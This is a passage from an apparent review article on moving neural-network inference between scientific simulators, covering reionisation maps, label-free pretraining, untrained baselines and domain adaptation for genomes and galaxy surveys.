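The same may be true of the mass-independent data, which have no near twin. Averages in the first version of the paper imply an error there of roughly 0.17 for the network trained on central-voxel data alone. The full-sphere network scored 0.32 and the zreion network roughly 0.74, and the mixture of all three scored 0.18. The mixture was thus far better than the average single simulator, at 0.41, but about as good as the best one. (The two versions of the paper differ slightly. The first gave 0.15 and 0.11 as the overall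 errors with two and three training simulators, instead of 0.17 and 0.13.)

The first version also contains the best evidence that mixing simulators can help for reasons beyond including one similar to the test simulator. A network trained on both full-sphere and zreion data scored 0.21 on the mass-independent set, better than networks trained on either alone, even though zreion is the crudest of the simulators and its data replaced half of the full-sphere cubes. However, adding zreion to the central-voxel training set slightly raised the error on full-sphere data, from 0.01 to 0.02.

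For real observations, no one knows which simulator is closest to the truth. Training on a mixture avoids the very large errors that come from choosing the wrong simulator. How well it works depends on whether any of the simulators resembles the real universe as closely as the central-voxel and full-sphere sets resemble each other. If none does, the results on the mass-independent and zreion data are a better guide to how well the network will perform.

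### How mixed training changes the weights

The two-number example from the first section shows why mixing can remove a shortcut. In that example, x1 measures θ with noise of variance 1 in both simulators, while x2 measures θ much more precisely in the source but is only noise in the target. Suppose θ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10, and we train a linear rule on equal numbers of examples from both simulators.

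Suppose the rule gives x2 a weight of b and x1 a weight of 1 − b. In the source, both numbers follow θ, so the only important error is the noise in x1, which contributes (1 − b)². In the target, the same noise remains, but the estimate also falls short of θ by bθ, because x2 no longer follows θ. This adds 100b² on average. Ignoring the tiny noise in x2, the average error over both is

(1 − b)² + 50b²,

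which is smallest when b = 1/51. The rule therefore gives x1 a weight of about 0.98 and x2 a weight of about 0.02. Training on the source alone had given almost the opposite, with weights of about 0.01 and 0.99.

The mixed rule also works on a third simulator that was not used in training. If x2 follows −θ there, its mean squared error is about 1.1, compared with 392 for the rule trained only on the source, which returns roughly −θ. On the source, however, mixed training raises the error from 0.01 to 0.96, because the rule no longer uses the more precise number.

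This protection depends on the second simulator breaking the link between x2 and θ. If x2 had followed θ in both training simulators, a model trained on both would have given x2 as much weight as before and failed just as badly on the third. Adding a very similar simulator to the training set therefore does little to keep a model from learning a shortcut that works in both.

### A separate shortcut for each simulator

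A linear rule uses the same weights for every input, but a neural network can learn to recognise which simulator an input came from and use whichever cue works best there. In the example, x2 has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the second simulator, so it is nearly always close to zero. In the source, it follows θ and is rarely that close to zero. A network could therefore learn to return x1 when x2 lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and x2 otherwise.

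| Rule | Error where x2 follows θ (source) | Error where x2 is noise (second simulator) | Error where x2 follows −θ (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained on the source | 0.01 | 98 | 392 |
| Linear, trained on both | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Recognises the simulator | 0.04 | 1.0 | About 400 |

On the two training simulators, the rule that recognises the simulator performs better than the mixed linear rule, so training would favour it. On the third simulator, it performs slightly worse than the rule trained on the source alone, because it treats most inputs as coming from the source and returns x2. A test on new data from the training simulators would not reveal this problem.

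Zhou and La Plante (2021), in *Understanding the Impact of Semi-numeric Reionization Models when using CNNs*, found signs of this kind of behaviour in an earlier experiment with 21cmFAST and zreion. Their networks estimated the optical depth, which measures how much free electrons have scattered the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Earlier reionisation means a higher optical depth. The researchers filtered the maps to imitate the limited resolution of the radio telescope HERA and the loss of data to emission from the Milky Way.

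The network trained on 21cmFAST was accurate to within 5 per cent on new maps from that simulator, but its errors on zreion ranged from a few per cent to more than 20 per cent. Training on zreion and testing on 21cmFAST also gave large errors. The networks' uncertainty estimates rose on the unfamiliar simulator, but by far too little. For the network trained on 21cmFAST, the average estimated uncertainty rose only from 0.0019 to 0.0026, while a 20 per cent error is about 0.01.

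The shortcut may be related to the midpoint of reionisation, the time when half the hydrogen was ionised. The midpoint predicts the optical depth well in both simulators, but the relation between them differs. A network that estimated the midpoint and converted it to an optical depth using one simulator's relation would give wrong values on the other. Zhou and La Plante did not test whether their networks did this.

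The researchers found that the networks relied mostly on late times, when the simulators' maps differ most. Networks trained only on slices from redshifts below about 8 did almost as well on their own simulator as those trained on all 30 slices. The researchers also replaced the late slices of five 21cmFAST cubes with slices from zreion cubes that had similar histories. The network trained on zreion then gave much better estimates, so the late slices had caused much of its error on these cubes.

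Early in training, the errors on both simulators fell together. Later, the error kept falling on the simulator used for training but levelled off or rose on the other. Zhou and La Plante suggest that the networks first learned features that both simulators share, then added features specific to one. Stopping before the errors diverged would not have been a good remedy, because they judged that the networks were still inaccurate on both simulators. Widening the filters from 3 pixels to 11, which let them capture larger structures, narrowed the gap between simulators but made the estimates less accurate. The maps therefore seem to contain a coarse cue that works in both simulators but is less precise than the fine detail.

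A network trained on both simulators had errors below 5 per cent on each. To see how, Zhou and La Plante mapped how strongly each pixel affected the network's estimates. The maps for a 21cmFAST cube and a zreion cube had different contrasts, which they took as a sign that the network could still distinguish the simulators. It might therefore have performed well by learning the details of each simulator instead of their common features. This evidence is weak because it comes from one cube per simulator, and the two cubes had different optical depths. When Solt and colleagues made similar maps for their own networks, the patterns varied from cube to cube and did not explain why mixed training had helped.

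The errors that Solt and colleagues measured are better evidence. Their networks trained on three simulators had an error of 0.13 on data from the unseen simulator and 0.03 on data from the training simulators. A network that used only cues shared by all four simulators should do about as well on both, as the mixed linear rule did with errors of 1.1 and 1.0. The networks therefore probably still used some cues that do not carry over. One such cue may be the exact number of fully ionised cells, which gives the progress of reionisation directly in zreion but not in 21cmFAST, where cells can be partly ionised.

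The number of simulators may explain why mixing worked less well here than in robotics. Tobin and colleagues used thousands of random textures, too many for a network to learn a separate rule for each, which is much easier with three simulators. Zhou and La Plante suggested using a classifier penalty to discourage the network from learning separate rules. Jo and colleagues later used this kind of penalty on galaxy formation suites, but on average it helped little on unseen suites.

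### Inference from the power spectrum

Inference can also fail across reionisation simulators when it uses a hand-designed statistic. Berklas and Pober tested 21CMMC, the standard program for interpreting measurements of the 21 cm signal. It runs 21cmFAST with many different settings and looks for those whose power spectra best match the data, rather than using a trained network.

They made 100 pairs of simulated observations, identical except that one of each pair used full-sphere flagging and the other central-voxel flagging. They then fitted each observation with both versions of 21cmFAST. The fits varied two settings, the efficiency ζ and the minimum temperature of a halo that can form stars, which determines its minimum mass. The table gives the average squared error in each setting, divided by the square of its stated uncertainty. A value near 1 means the stated uncertainties are about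 right.

| Flagging in the data | Flagging in the fit | Score for ζ | Score for minimum temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sphere | Full-sphere | 22.1 | 7.6 |
| Central-voxel | Central-voxel | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Full-sphere | Central-voxel | 42.4 | 78.2 |
| Central-voxel | Full-sphere | 40.1 | 11.0 |

The method was overconfident even when the versions matched, and did worse when they differed. Full-sphere flagging and a higher ζ both make larger bubbles, so fitting full-sphere data with central-voxel flagging gives a ζ that is too high. In one case, the fit returned 138 when the true value was 63. The fitted power spectra still matched the data almost as well as when the versions agreed, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the wrong settings.

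These settings belong to 21cmFAST and have no exact counterpart in the real universe. Berklas and Pober therefore also calculated the midpoint and duration of reionisation from the best fits. When they fitted central-voxel data with the full-sphere version, the midpoint was mostly right but the duration was consistently too short. They did not calculate uncertainties for these two quantities. Adding realistic noise made the mismatch worse. The noise is strongest at early times, so the fits relied more on late times, when the two versions differ most.

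Solt and colleagues' networks, by contrast, estimated the duration well across the same two flagging methods. Here a learned summary transferred better than a fixed feature, although the two studies used different data and measures of error. The networks may have benefited from training on a wider range of galaxy properties, but Berklas and Pober got similar results when they briefly tried a more flexible model of galaxies. Version 4 of 21cmFAST, released in April 2025, replaced both flagging methods, so the exact errors may not apply to it, though it still relies on other approximations.

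Krishna, Moorkanat and colleagues (2026), in *Constraining the neutral hydrogen fraction during reionization*, found a similar problem with a different simulator. They trained networks on 21cmFAST to take the fraction of hydrogen that is still neutral and predict the power spectrum and the bispectrum, which measures how fluctuations on three scales are related. They used these predictions to infer the neutral fraction from simulated observations. When the observations also came from 21cmFAST, adding the bispectrum made the posteriors about 16 times narrower. When they came from another simulator, ReionYuga, it made the posteriors only 1.4 times narrower, and the estimates were often wrong by more than their stated uncertainty.

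The two gains are not directly comparable, because the fits to ReionYuga included three extra parameters to absorb differences between the simulators. Without these parameters, the inference failed badly at the later times. Krishna and colleagues argue that extrapolation did not cause the bias, since the true neutral fraction was always within the training range. At redshift 8, for example, it was 0.50, and the training values ran from 0.02 to 0.95. However, two simulators can produce differently shaped bubbles at the same neutral fraction, so the power spectrum or bispectrum from ReionYuga may still have been unlike any in the training set.

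Krishna and colleagues suggested training on several simulators as a possible solution but did not try it. *Towards a Robust Machine-Learning Pipeline for 21-cm Cosmology Data Analysis I* (2025) uses only 21cmFAST for its 1,000 training simulations, and explains that the simulators' different approximations and limitations make it hard to combine them all in one analysis.

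## Pretraining without labels: a frozen encoder moved to a costlier simulator

An encoder trained to estimate a simulator's parameters learns to keep whatever predicts those parameters in that simulator. Training on several simulators changes the data but not this objective. Another approach is to train the encoder on a task that does not involve the parameters, freeze it, and use labels (the known parameter values) only to fit the read-out. Pietschke, Heneka and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-simulator transfer with foundation model summaries*, tested this approach on simulated maps of reionisation. They trained an encoder called SKATR on maps from the fast simulator 21cmFAST, then applied it to maps from a simulator that needs far more computation.

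### Predicting the hidden part of a map

Each map has two directions on the sky and a third axis for distance, which also represents time because light from farther away left earlier. Training repeats these steps:

1. Divide the map into 3,072 patches, 8 by 8 on the sky and 48 along the time axis.
2. Choose a rectangle on the sky and hide every patch inside it, at all times. Each map gets four rectangles, one after another. Two cover 60 to 80 per cent of the sky area and two cover 10 to 20 per cent.
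3. Pass the visible patches to the encoder. It turns each one into an embedding, a list of 360 numbers that depends on the patch and its visible surroundings.
4. Pass the complete map to a second network, the reference network, which produces an embedding for every patch, including the hidden ones.
5. Use a small third network, the predictor, to estimate the reference embeddings of the hidden patches from the encoder's embeddings of the visible ones.

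Training adjusts the encoder f and the predictor h to minimise

L = average of |h(f(visible patches)) − g(whole map)| over the hidden patches,

where g is the reference network. The researchers then discard g and h, and average the encoder's embeddings over all the patches of a map. The result is a summary of 360 numbers.

The reference network has the same architecture as the encoder, but its weights are random and never change. If training adjusted both networks, they could output the same constant for every map and reach zero error without learning anything. The usual safeguard is to make the reference network a slow moving average of the encoder, as Ore, Heneka and Plehn (2024) did in *SKATR*, which introduced the encoder. Pietschke and colleagues found that training was more stable with a fixed reference. A network with random weights still gives different maps different embeddings,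 so a constant output would predict them badly.

### Why the encoder may keep more

The visible part of a map can reveal properties that the whole map shares, such as how early reionisation began and how large the ionised bubbles grew. Bubble positions are largely random, so it cannot reveal where bubbles lie deep inside a hidden region. The shared properties depend on the simulator's parameters, so training encourages the encoder to represent the parameters' effects, even though it is not given their values. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Celia*, which describes a label-free encoder for galaxy catalogues.

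The two-number example from the first section shows how hiding data can protect a neglected cue. A network trained to estimate θ in the source gives x1 a weight of only 1/101, because the more precise x2 is always available. Suppose the network is instead trained to predict one of the two numbers, hidden at random, from the other. Whenever x2 is hidden, x1 is the only input, so the encoder must learn to pass it on. If the summary has room for both numbers, a read-out refitted on the target can give x2 no weight and reach the best possible standard deviation of 1.

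Pretraining without labels gives only limited protection against shortcuts. Training an encoder to fill gaps also rewards it for representing a simulator's quirks if they help predict one region from another. It doesn't reward the encoder for keeping a detail that doesn't help predict other regions, even if that detail depends on the parameters. A summary with few dimensions may still have to mix or drop cues.

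Ore and colleagues found some evidence that an encoder trained without labels keeps information about features absent from its training data. They trained the encoder on coarse 21cmFAST simulations, froze it, and applied it to finer simulations with added noise. One parameter was the mass of a hypothetical warm dark matter particle, which affects the formation of small structures. The coarse simulations could not resolve this effect, so their maps contained no information about the mass. Even so, a read-out fitted to the encoder's summaries of the finer maps estimated the mass about as well as a network trained on those maps from scratch.

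### Cheap and costly maps

The target maps come from Loreli II, a set of simulations that follow radiation through the gas instead of using 21cmFAST's approximate rule for marking ionised regions. Each target map takes 300 to 500 CPU hours, while a source map takes about 0.25. The 7,667 target maps took about 3.1 million CPU hours, and the 67,325 source maps took about 17,000.

The two simulators also vary different parameters. The source varies six, which describe how stars form in halos of different mass, how much ionising light escapes, and the X-rays that heat the gas. The target varies five: the timescale of star formation, the minimum mass of a star-forming halo, the strength of X-rays, the share of high-energy X-rays, and the fraction of ionising light that escapes late in reionisation. A read-out trained on the source would therefore predict the wrong parameters, so the researchers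 had to train a new one with target labels.

Only the encoder is transferred without training on target maps. The read-out is trained on labelled target maps, so the experiment mainly measures how much information the summary has lost and provides little evidence about the bias that an old read-out would have caused. The researchers also cropped the source maps to a period within the one the target maps cover, reduced both sets to the same grid and shifted their typical brightness to a common value. This removed some simple differences between the simulators before the encoder was applied to the target maps.

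Pietschke and colleagues compared three encoders with the same architecture. The label-free encoder and the supervised source encoder both trained on all 67,325 source maps, but only the supervised one learned to estimate the six source parameters. The target-trained encoder learned to estimate the five target parameters, using only the labelled target maps available in each test. All three produced summaries of 360 numbers and received the same kind of read-out, a network that turns random numbers into samples from the posterior. For each encoder, the researchers combined the samples from an ensemble of five read-outs and tested them on 1,150 target maps held out from all training.

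### Results without noise

The table gives R², averaged over the five target parameters. "All labels" means 6,517 labelled target maps.

| Encoder | No noise, all labels | No noise, 500 labels | Telescope noise, all labels | Telescope noise, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free, source maps | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Supervised, source maps | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Supervised, target maps | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

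The first column understates the differences, because all three scores are close to 1. The label-free encoder left 2 per cent of the variation in the parameters unexplained, compared with 6 per cent for the supervised source encoder. The average posterior width, as a fraction of the spread of the true values, was 0.08 for the label-free encoder, 0.18 for the supervised source encoder and 0.13 for the target-trained one.

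With 2,500 labels, the label-free encoder reached an R² of 0.97, slightly higher than the target-trained encoder reached with all 6,517. Simulating the additional 4,000 or so target maps takes roughly 1.6 million CPU hours. Pretraining the label-free encoder took about 60 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the computing time for the source maps.

The target-trained encoder did better when the researchers retrained it on randomly rotated and reflected maps, as they report in an appendix. This is a standard technique that does not change the physics. With all labels, the retrained encoder matched the label-free one. With 500 labels, its R² rose from 0.59 to about 0.78, which was still 0.12 below the label-free encoder. Leaving out the technique therefore accounted for more than half of the original gap at 500 labels. The label-free encoder did not need the technique, but it had the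 advantage of 67,325 additional maps.

The target-trained encoder also gave posteriors for the share of high-energy X-rays that were too narrow, probably because the encoder and the read-out learned from the same labelled maps. If the encoder partly memorised those maps, its summaries would look more informative in training than they are on new maps. The overconfidence disappeared with rotated and reflected maps, which fits this explanation. The label-free posteriors were well calibrated for four parameters and slightly too wide for the fifth.

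Comparing the two source encoders gives a kind of evidence for a shortcut that most of the earlier cases lacked. The label-free encoder, trained on the same source maps, retained more information about the target, so the supervised encoder must have left out something useful. However, it may have done so because predicting the six source parameters did not require that information, rather than because a cue changed its meaning. The results for single parameters do not settle this. The minimum halo mass and the star-formation timescale were both fixed in the source maps, yet the supervised encoder's summaries predicted them on the target with R² values of 0.98 and 0.94, respectively. The label-free encoder reached 0.99 for the timescale.

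### Results with telescope noise

The researchers then added the noise expected from 1,080 hours of observation with the Square Kilometre Array, a large radio telescope, and removed the part of the signal that brighter radio sources would contaminate. They kept the two source encoders frozen, and neither had been trained on noisy maps. They retrained the target-trained encoder on noisy target maps and fitted all the read-outs to noisy maps.

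With all labels, adding noise lowered R² by 21 per cent for the supervised source encoder and by 4 per cent for the label-free encoder. Pietschke and colleagues conclude that the label-free features are close to five times more robust to noise, but this ratio depends on the measure. The average posterior width roughly doubled for both encoders, from 0.08 to 0.17 for the label-free one and from 0.18 to 0.40 for the supervised one. The supervised encoder started with wider posteriors, and doubling a wide posterior lowers R² much more than doubling a narrow one. The label-free encoder is clearly better on noisy maps, but much of its advantage was already present without noise.

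The target-trained encoder came close in accuracy, with an R² of 0.91, but its posteriors were too narrow for several parameters. The researchers did not test rotated and reflected maps with noise, so it is unknown whether such maps would again have removed the overconfidence.

### The width of the summary

An R² of 0.94 without noise is a good result for an encoder trained with labels from another simulator. By contrast, among the networks that Sáez-Casares and colleagues trained on coarse simulations, the one with the best score on the source simulations gave a posterior volume three times that of the power spectrum. One likely reason for the difference is the size of the summary. Each of those networks supplied only its two final estimates, whereas Pietschke and colleagues discarded the supervised encoder's final regression layers and used the 360-number summary that came before them.

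In the two-number example, a network could carry x1 and x2 separately through its inner layers and combine them only at the end. Its final output would be nearly useless in the target, but a new read-out attached one layer earlier would lose no information. Training for the source parameters neither requires a wide layer to keep the two cues separate nor forces it to combine them. The weak-lensing encoder of Saoulis and colleagues, which also transferred well when frozen, produced a summary of 16 numbers.

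The earlier experiment by Ore and colleagues fits this explanation. Their supervised source encoder produced a summary of 144 numbers, compared with 360 for the label-free one, and usually did worse than a network trained on the target from scratch. It did worst on the dark matter mass and the minimum temperature of star-forming halos, the two parameters whose effects changed most between the coarse and fine simulations. In the newer experiment, where each summary had 360 numbers, the supervised source encoder did better than the target-trained one when 500 labels were used and nearly as well when all of them were used.

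The two experiments also used different simulators and trained their networks differently, so width may not be the cause. The narrower encoder had about a ninth as many weights, although Ore and colleagues report that shrinking the label-free encoder made it only slightly worse. One could test the effect of width directly, without new simulations, by fitting a new read-out to the supervised encoder's six final outputs and comparing it with the read-out that uses all 360 numbers.

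### Label-free summaries with an old read-out

An encoder trained without labels can still give biased answers on another simulator if its read-out stays the same. Akhmetzhanova, Mishra-Sharma and Dvorkin (2023), in *Data Compression and Inference in Cosmology with Self-Supervised Machine Learning*, trained encoders on maps of total matter from IllustrisTNG or SIMBA. They trained each encoder to give similar summaries to different slices of the same simulation without making all the summaries in a batch alike. They then applied each encoder, with its original read-out, to the other suite.

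The label-free networks did slightly worse there than supervised ones. When moved from IllustrisTNG to SIMBA, for example, they had errors of 5.3 per cent for Ωm and 3.2 per cent for σ8, compared with 5.0 and 3.2 per cent for the supervised networks. Both kinds of network also made similar systematic errors in Ωm. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues concluded that the summaries had absorbed some of the simulations' biases, since the training task did not penalise this. They suggested using pairs of maps that share their cosmology but come from different galaxy formation models. An encoder trained to give both maps the same summary would have to ignore the differences between the models. They demonstrated the idea only on a simple formula for the power spectrum, because no suitable set of paired simulations existed.

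*Celia* separates bias from lost information more clearly. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder to fill in hidden properties of galaxies and their halos, such as a galaxy's stellar mass, from the remaining ones. The training catalogues came from IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid and matching gravity-only simulations. They shifted the masses slightly at random so that the network could not infer Ωm from the mass of a single simulation particle, the cue suspected in the gravity-code tests. They then froze the encoder and applied it to catalogues from Swift-EAGLE, a suite not used in its training.

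| Read-out | R² for Ωm on Swift-EAGLE | Result for σ8 on Swift-EAGLE |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on the three training suites | 0.825 | Too high by 0.32 on average |
| Fitted on 20 Swift-EAGLE simulations | At least 0.94 | R² of at least 0.87 |
| Fitted on 700 Swift-EAGLE simulations | 0.999 | R² of 0.992 |

σ8 varied only between 0.6 and 1.0, so an average error of 0.32 made the old read-out useless for this parameter. Yet the encoder had lost almost no information about it, since a simple linear read-out recovered σ8 once it had labels from the new suite. The summary was extremely wide, with nearly 33,000 numbers before further compression. The catalogues also listed quantities that a survey cannot observe directly, such as the mass of dark matter in each halo. Zhang and colleagues did not run a supervised or an untrained encoder on Swift-EAGLE, so the test does not show how much of this success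 came from label-free training.

### What the reionisation experiment leaves untested

Pietschke and colleagues did not compare their label-free summary with a fixed, hand-designed one. A read-out fitted to the power spectra of the same target maps would provide that comparison, which is especially important with only 500 labels because simple features often do well with so few. They also used only one target simulator, and their noise model left out telescope calibration errors and imperfect removal of brighter radio sources.

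Each source encoder also came from a single training run. The ensembles varied only the read-out, so they do not show how much the results depend on the encoder's random seed. Sáez-Casares and colleagues found large differences in target performance between networks with similar source scores, although those networks also differed in architecture. The label-free encoder's lead at every number of labels is weaker evidence than it seems, because every comparison used the same two source encoders.

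Pietschke, Heneka and Meriot (2026), in their conference abstract *A Foundation Model for 21cm cosmology*, attribute the robustness to the training objective, not the amount of data. Both source encoders used the same maps, so the objective seems to matter. But the researchers never varied the number of source maps, and the label-free encoder might lose its advantage with far fewer of them. Their working hypothesis is that the encoder transfers because predicting hidden regions of different sizes makes it represent the physics that connects large and small scales. They have not yet examined what the 360 numbers represent.

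A comparison with an untrained encoder is also missing. A network with random weights computes hundreds of features of its input, and a read-out trained on labels can often combine them usefully. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi proved a version of this for random features of time series. The reference network in the reionisation experiment was an untrained copy of the encoder, so the researchers could have fitted a read-out to its embeddings with little extra work.

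### Untrained networks as a baseline

Work in other fields shows why this comparison is needed. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) froze seven pretrained networks and randomly initialised copies of them, then fitted classifiers to their outputs on up to 27 data sets. Pretraining raised accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points on average, from 66.4 to 68.9 per cent. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gain was statistically significant for one of the seven networks. A much simpler method based on random filters was more accurate on average than any pretrained network.

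Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a similar pattern in recordings of brain activity. For three of the six models they tested, a copy with random weights did at least as well as the pretrained one at classifying sleep stages and emotions. No frozen model beat a standard hand-designed feature, the signal's strength in five frequency bands, at recognising emotions or imagined movements. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) applies the same control to brain scans and reports that even an untrained network's features reveal where a scan was made. Finding such information in a pretrained network therefore does not show that pretraining put it there.

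### Pretraining on the wrong wavelengths

Le Lain, Cessateur and Lefèvre (2026), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, compared pretrained encoders with an untrained network and hand-designed features. They studied the spectra of auroras, which show how strongly the upper atmosphere glows at each wavelength. An instrument in Norway had recorded about 330,000 spectra, but an expert had labelled only 811, marking which of seven signatures each contained.

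The researchers trained an encoder on 223,065 unlabelled spectra by hiding 35 per cent of each spectrum and reconstructing it. They also used three existing encoders, pretrained on infrared spectra of stars, optical spectra of galaxies, and general time series. They froze all four encoders and fitted the same kind of linear read-out to each. As a hand-designed alternative, they used 13 features, mainly the brightness of certain spectral lines and the ratios between them. The score is the average precision over the seven signatures, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

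| Encoder or features | Wavelengths in pretraining (nm) | Score with all labels | Score with 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auroral spectra | 405–687 | 0.863 | 0.829 |
| 13 hand-designed features | None | 0.861 | 0.823 |
| Galaxy spectra | 360–980 | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| Time series | None | 0.824 | 0.758 |
| Untrained network | None | 0.816 | 0.683 |
| Star spectra | 1,515–1,694 | 0.789 | 0.701 |

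The encoder pretrained on star spectra did worse than the untrained network when all labels were available. Its training wavelengths did not overlap with those of the auroral spectra, whereas the galaxy encoder's range included them. Le Lain and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on sharing the measured wavelengths. The evidence is limited to three external encoders, which also differ in architecture and training. The untrained network had the auroral encoder's architecture, so the star encoder's low score could partly reflect a less suitable design. Comparing the star encoder with an untrained copy of itself would separate the two explanations.

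Pretraining on auroral spectra only matched the hand-designed features, and combining the two gave no significant gain. Pretraining beat the untrained network by 0.047 with all the labels and by 0.146 with a tenth of them. More labels can thus make up for much of what an encoder lacks, which may also be why the three reionisation encoders' scores were so much closer with 6,517 labels than with 500.

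Two details of the method favour the auroral encoder. Spectra from the same night appeared in both the training and test sets, so the scores do not measure how well the read-outs work on new nights. Le Lain and colleagues also used the 811 labelled spectra to decide when to stop pretraining. These target labels were useful even though the encoder was trained without them, because its classification score peaked early and then fell by 0.02 while its reconstruction of hidden parts of the spectrum kept improving.

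## Adapting summaries with data from the target: genomes and galaxy surveys

The encoders in the reionisation experiment never trained on target maps. But scientists usually have data from the target before they train a network, such as sequenced genomes or a galaxy survey, and don't know only the parameters that produced them. Domain adaptation uses these unlabelled data during training. The network learns to estimate parameters from labelled source simulations, while a penalty discourages differences between its summaries of the simulations and its summaries of the target data. The control samples used in particle physics have known answers, but the target data don't need them.

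### Matching the distributions of summaries

Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, write the training objective as

L = average of −log q(θ | f(x)) + λ · D(f(x), f(x′)).

Here f is the encoder, x is a source simulation, and x′ is a data set from the target. The first term is the usual prediction loss, which is computed only on the source because it requires labels. D measures how much the distributions of source and target summaries differ, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

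A common choice for D is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity score k(a, b) that is 1 when two summaries coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b),

where a and a′ are source summaries and b and b′ are target summaries. With a suitable score, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

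The other common choice is a classifier penalty like the one Jo and colleagues used on galaxy formation suites. Their classifier compared two labelled training suites and used no data from the test suites. In domain adaptation, the classifier instead compares source summaries with target summaries.

The two-number example from the first section shows how matching can remove a shortcut. Suppose θ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5 in both the source and the target. Then x1 has a variance of 26 in both, but x2 has a variance of about 25 in the source and 0.01 in the target, where it is only noise. A summary that relies on x2 is therefore distributed very differently in the source and the target. Among weighted sums of x1 and x2 whose distributions match, x1 alone is the most precise. A strong enough penalty can therefore lead the encoder to rely on x1, which works in both, even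 when θ is unknown for all the target data.

### Recombination and natural selection in genomes

Population geneticists train networks on simulated genomes to infer how a population evolved. Mo and Siepel (2023), in *Domain-adaptive neural networks improve supervised machine learning*, added a classifier penalty to two such networks. One, ReLERNN, estimates the recombination rate, how often chromosomes exchange segments at a given place in the genome. The other, SIA, detects selective sweeps, in which a beneficial mutation spreads quickly through a population. It also estimates the selection coefficient, which measures the mutation's advantage.

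Nobody knows the true answers for real genomes, so Mo and Siepel used more complex simulations as the target. In one experiment, the target included natural selection against harmful mutations in a gene, but the source did not. In the other, the source had the wrong population history. For ReLERNN, the source population had a constant size, while the target followed a reconstructed history of European populations. The table gives ReLERNN's average absolute error in the recombination rate, measured in recombinations per billion DNA letters per generation. True rates ranged from 0 to 62.5.

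| Difference between source and target | Standard network | Adapted network |
|---|---|---|
| Selection against harmful mutations | 5.60 | 4.41 |
| Population history | 8.06 | 5.45 |
| None, constant population | 4.05 | 4.13 |
| None, European history | 4.28 | 3.93 |

When the network was trained on the wrong population history, adaptation removed about 70 per cent of the extra error, measured against the error of 4.28 that a standard network reached when trained on the right one. Adaptation also did little harm when there was no mismatch. The difference of 0.35 in that case (the last row) may reflect ordinary variation between training runs. The reported significance tests don't account for that variation, because they treat the 25,000 test cases as the sample.

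SIA, which works from the family tree of the sampled DNA sequences, improved more. A simulator records this tree exactly, but researchers must infer it for real genomes. Mo and Siepel trained SIA on exact trees and applied it to inferred ones, which added another mismatch. The standard network was especially poor at estimating selection coefficients and tended to overestimate them. The adapted network came close to one trained on labelled target data. Adaptation helped even when errors in the inferred trees were the only mismatch, so part of SIA's gain does not depend on the model of evolution being wrong.

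Mo and Siepel also tested where the method fails. The method still helped SIA when the target population had shrunk to 5 per cent of its size for 1,000 generations, an event missing from the source. SIA had almost no ability to detect sweeps once they added selection against harmful mutations and an eightfold error in the recombination rate. With only a tenth as much target data as source data, the adapted network performed worse but was still clearly better than the standard one.

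The proportion of sweeps in the target data also mattered. Half the source examples were sweeps. Adaptation still helped when sweeps made up 20 or 80 per cent of the target, but it did harm when every target example was a sweep. Adaptation also did not extend the range of the estimates. A network trained on selection coefficients between 0.01 and 0.02 could not return a value below 0.01 after adaptation, even though the unlabelled target data came from that lower range.

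Finally, Mo and Siepel applied SIA to 12 sites in the genomes of people of European ancestry. The standard and adapted versions classified the same seven sites as sweeps. The estimated selection coefficient hardly changed for a mutation that helps adults digest milk, going from 0.010 to 0.0097. Five of the other six estimates changed by a factor of three or less, and one rose almost sixfold. The adapted network also gave each of the seven sites a higher probability of being a sweep, but this does not show that it was more accurate, because the true answers are unknown.

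These experiments do not show whether the standard networks had lost information or gave biased answers from adequate summaries. The standard ReLERNN underestimated recombination rates. Refitting its read-out on labelled target simulations might have removed this bias, but Mo and Siepel did not report that test. The adaptation results do not settle the question either, because adaptation changed the encoder and the read-out together.

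*A Novel Approach Utilizing Domain Adversarial Neural Networks* (2024) later used the same kind of network to study sweeps. *The persistence and loss of hard selective sweeps* (2026) applied it to ancient and modern human DNA and reported that hard sweeps, which start from a single copy of a mutation, were more common throughout human history than soft sweeps, which start from several.

### Galaxy clustering

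A genome provides many regions to compare with simulations, but a galaxy survey is often a single observation. Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, adapted summaries to one such survey, BOSS. An earlier analysis had described the BOSS galaxies with 3,677 wavelet scattering coefficients, a fixed feature like the one used on weak-lensing maps. It then trained a read-out on 20,000 simulated catalogues. The resulting estimates of σ8 were biased on catalogues from other simulators. On the real BOSS data, read-outs that had done equally well in training gave clearly different posteriors.

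Pierre and colleagues had three sets of test catalogues, all with nearly the same cosmological parameters.

| Test set | Catalogues | Difference from the training simulator |
|---|---|---|
| TEST0 | 500 | None |
| TEST1 | 500 | Another program for finding halos and a simpler rule for placing galaxies in them |
| TEST2 | 1,000 | Other gravity simulations and a third program for finding halos |

In the first of two steps, they compared the average of each coefficient in TEST0 and TEST1 and dropped every coefficient whose average differed by more than one standard deviation. The largest difference was 12 standard deviations, and the cut removed just under half of the coefficients, mostly those that describe small scales. TEST0 and TEST1 have the same parameters, so these differences can only come from the simulators.

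The second step uses the real survey. A small network transforms the remaining coefficients and trains together with the read-out, under an MMD penalty on the difference between the simulated summaries and the observed one. Pierre and colleagues designed this network to discard part of its input, because the read-out could otherwise learn to undo the transformation.

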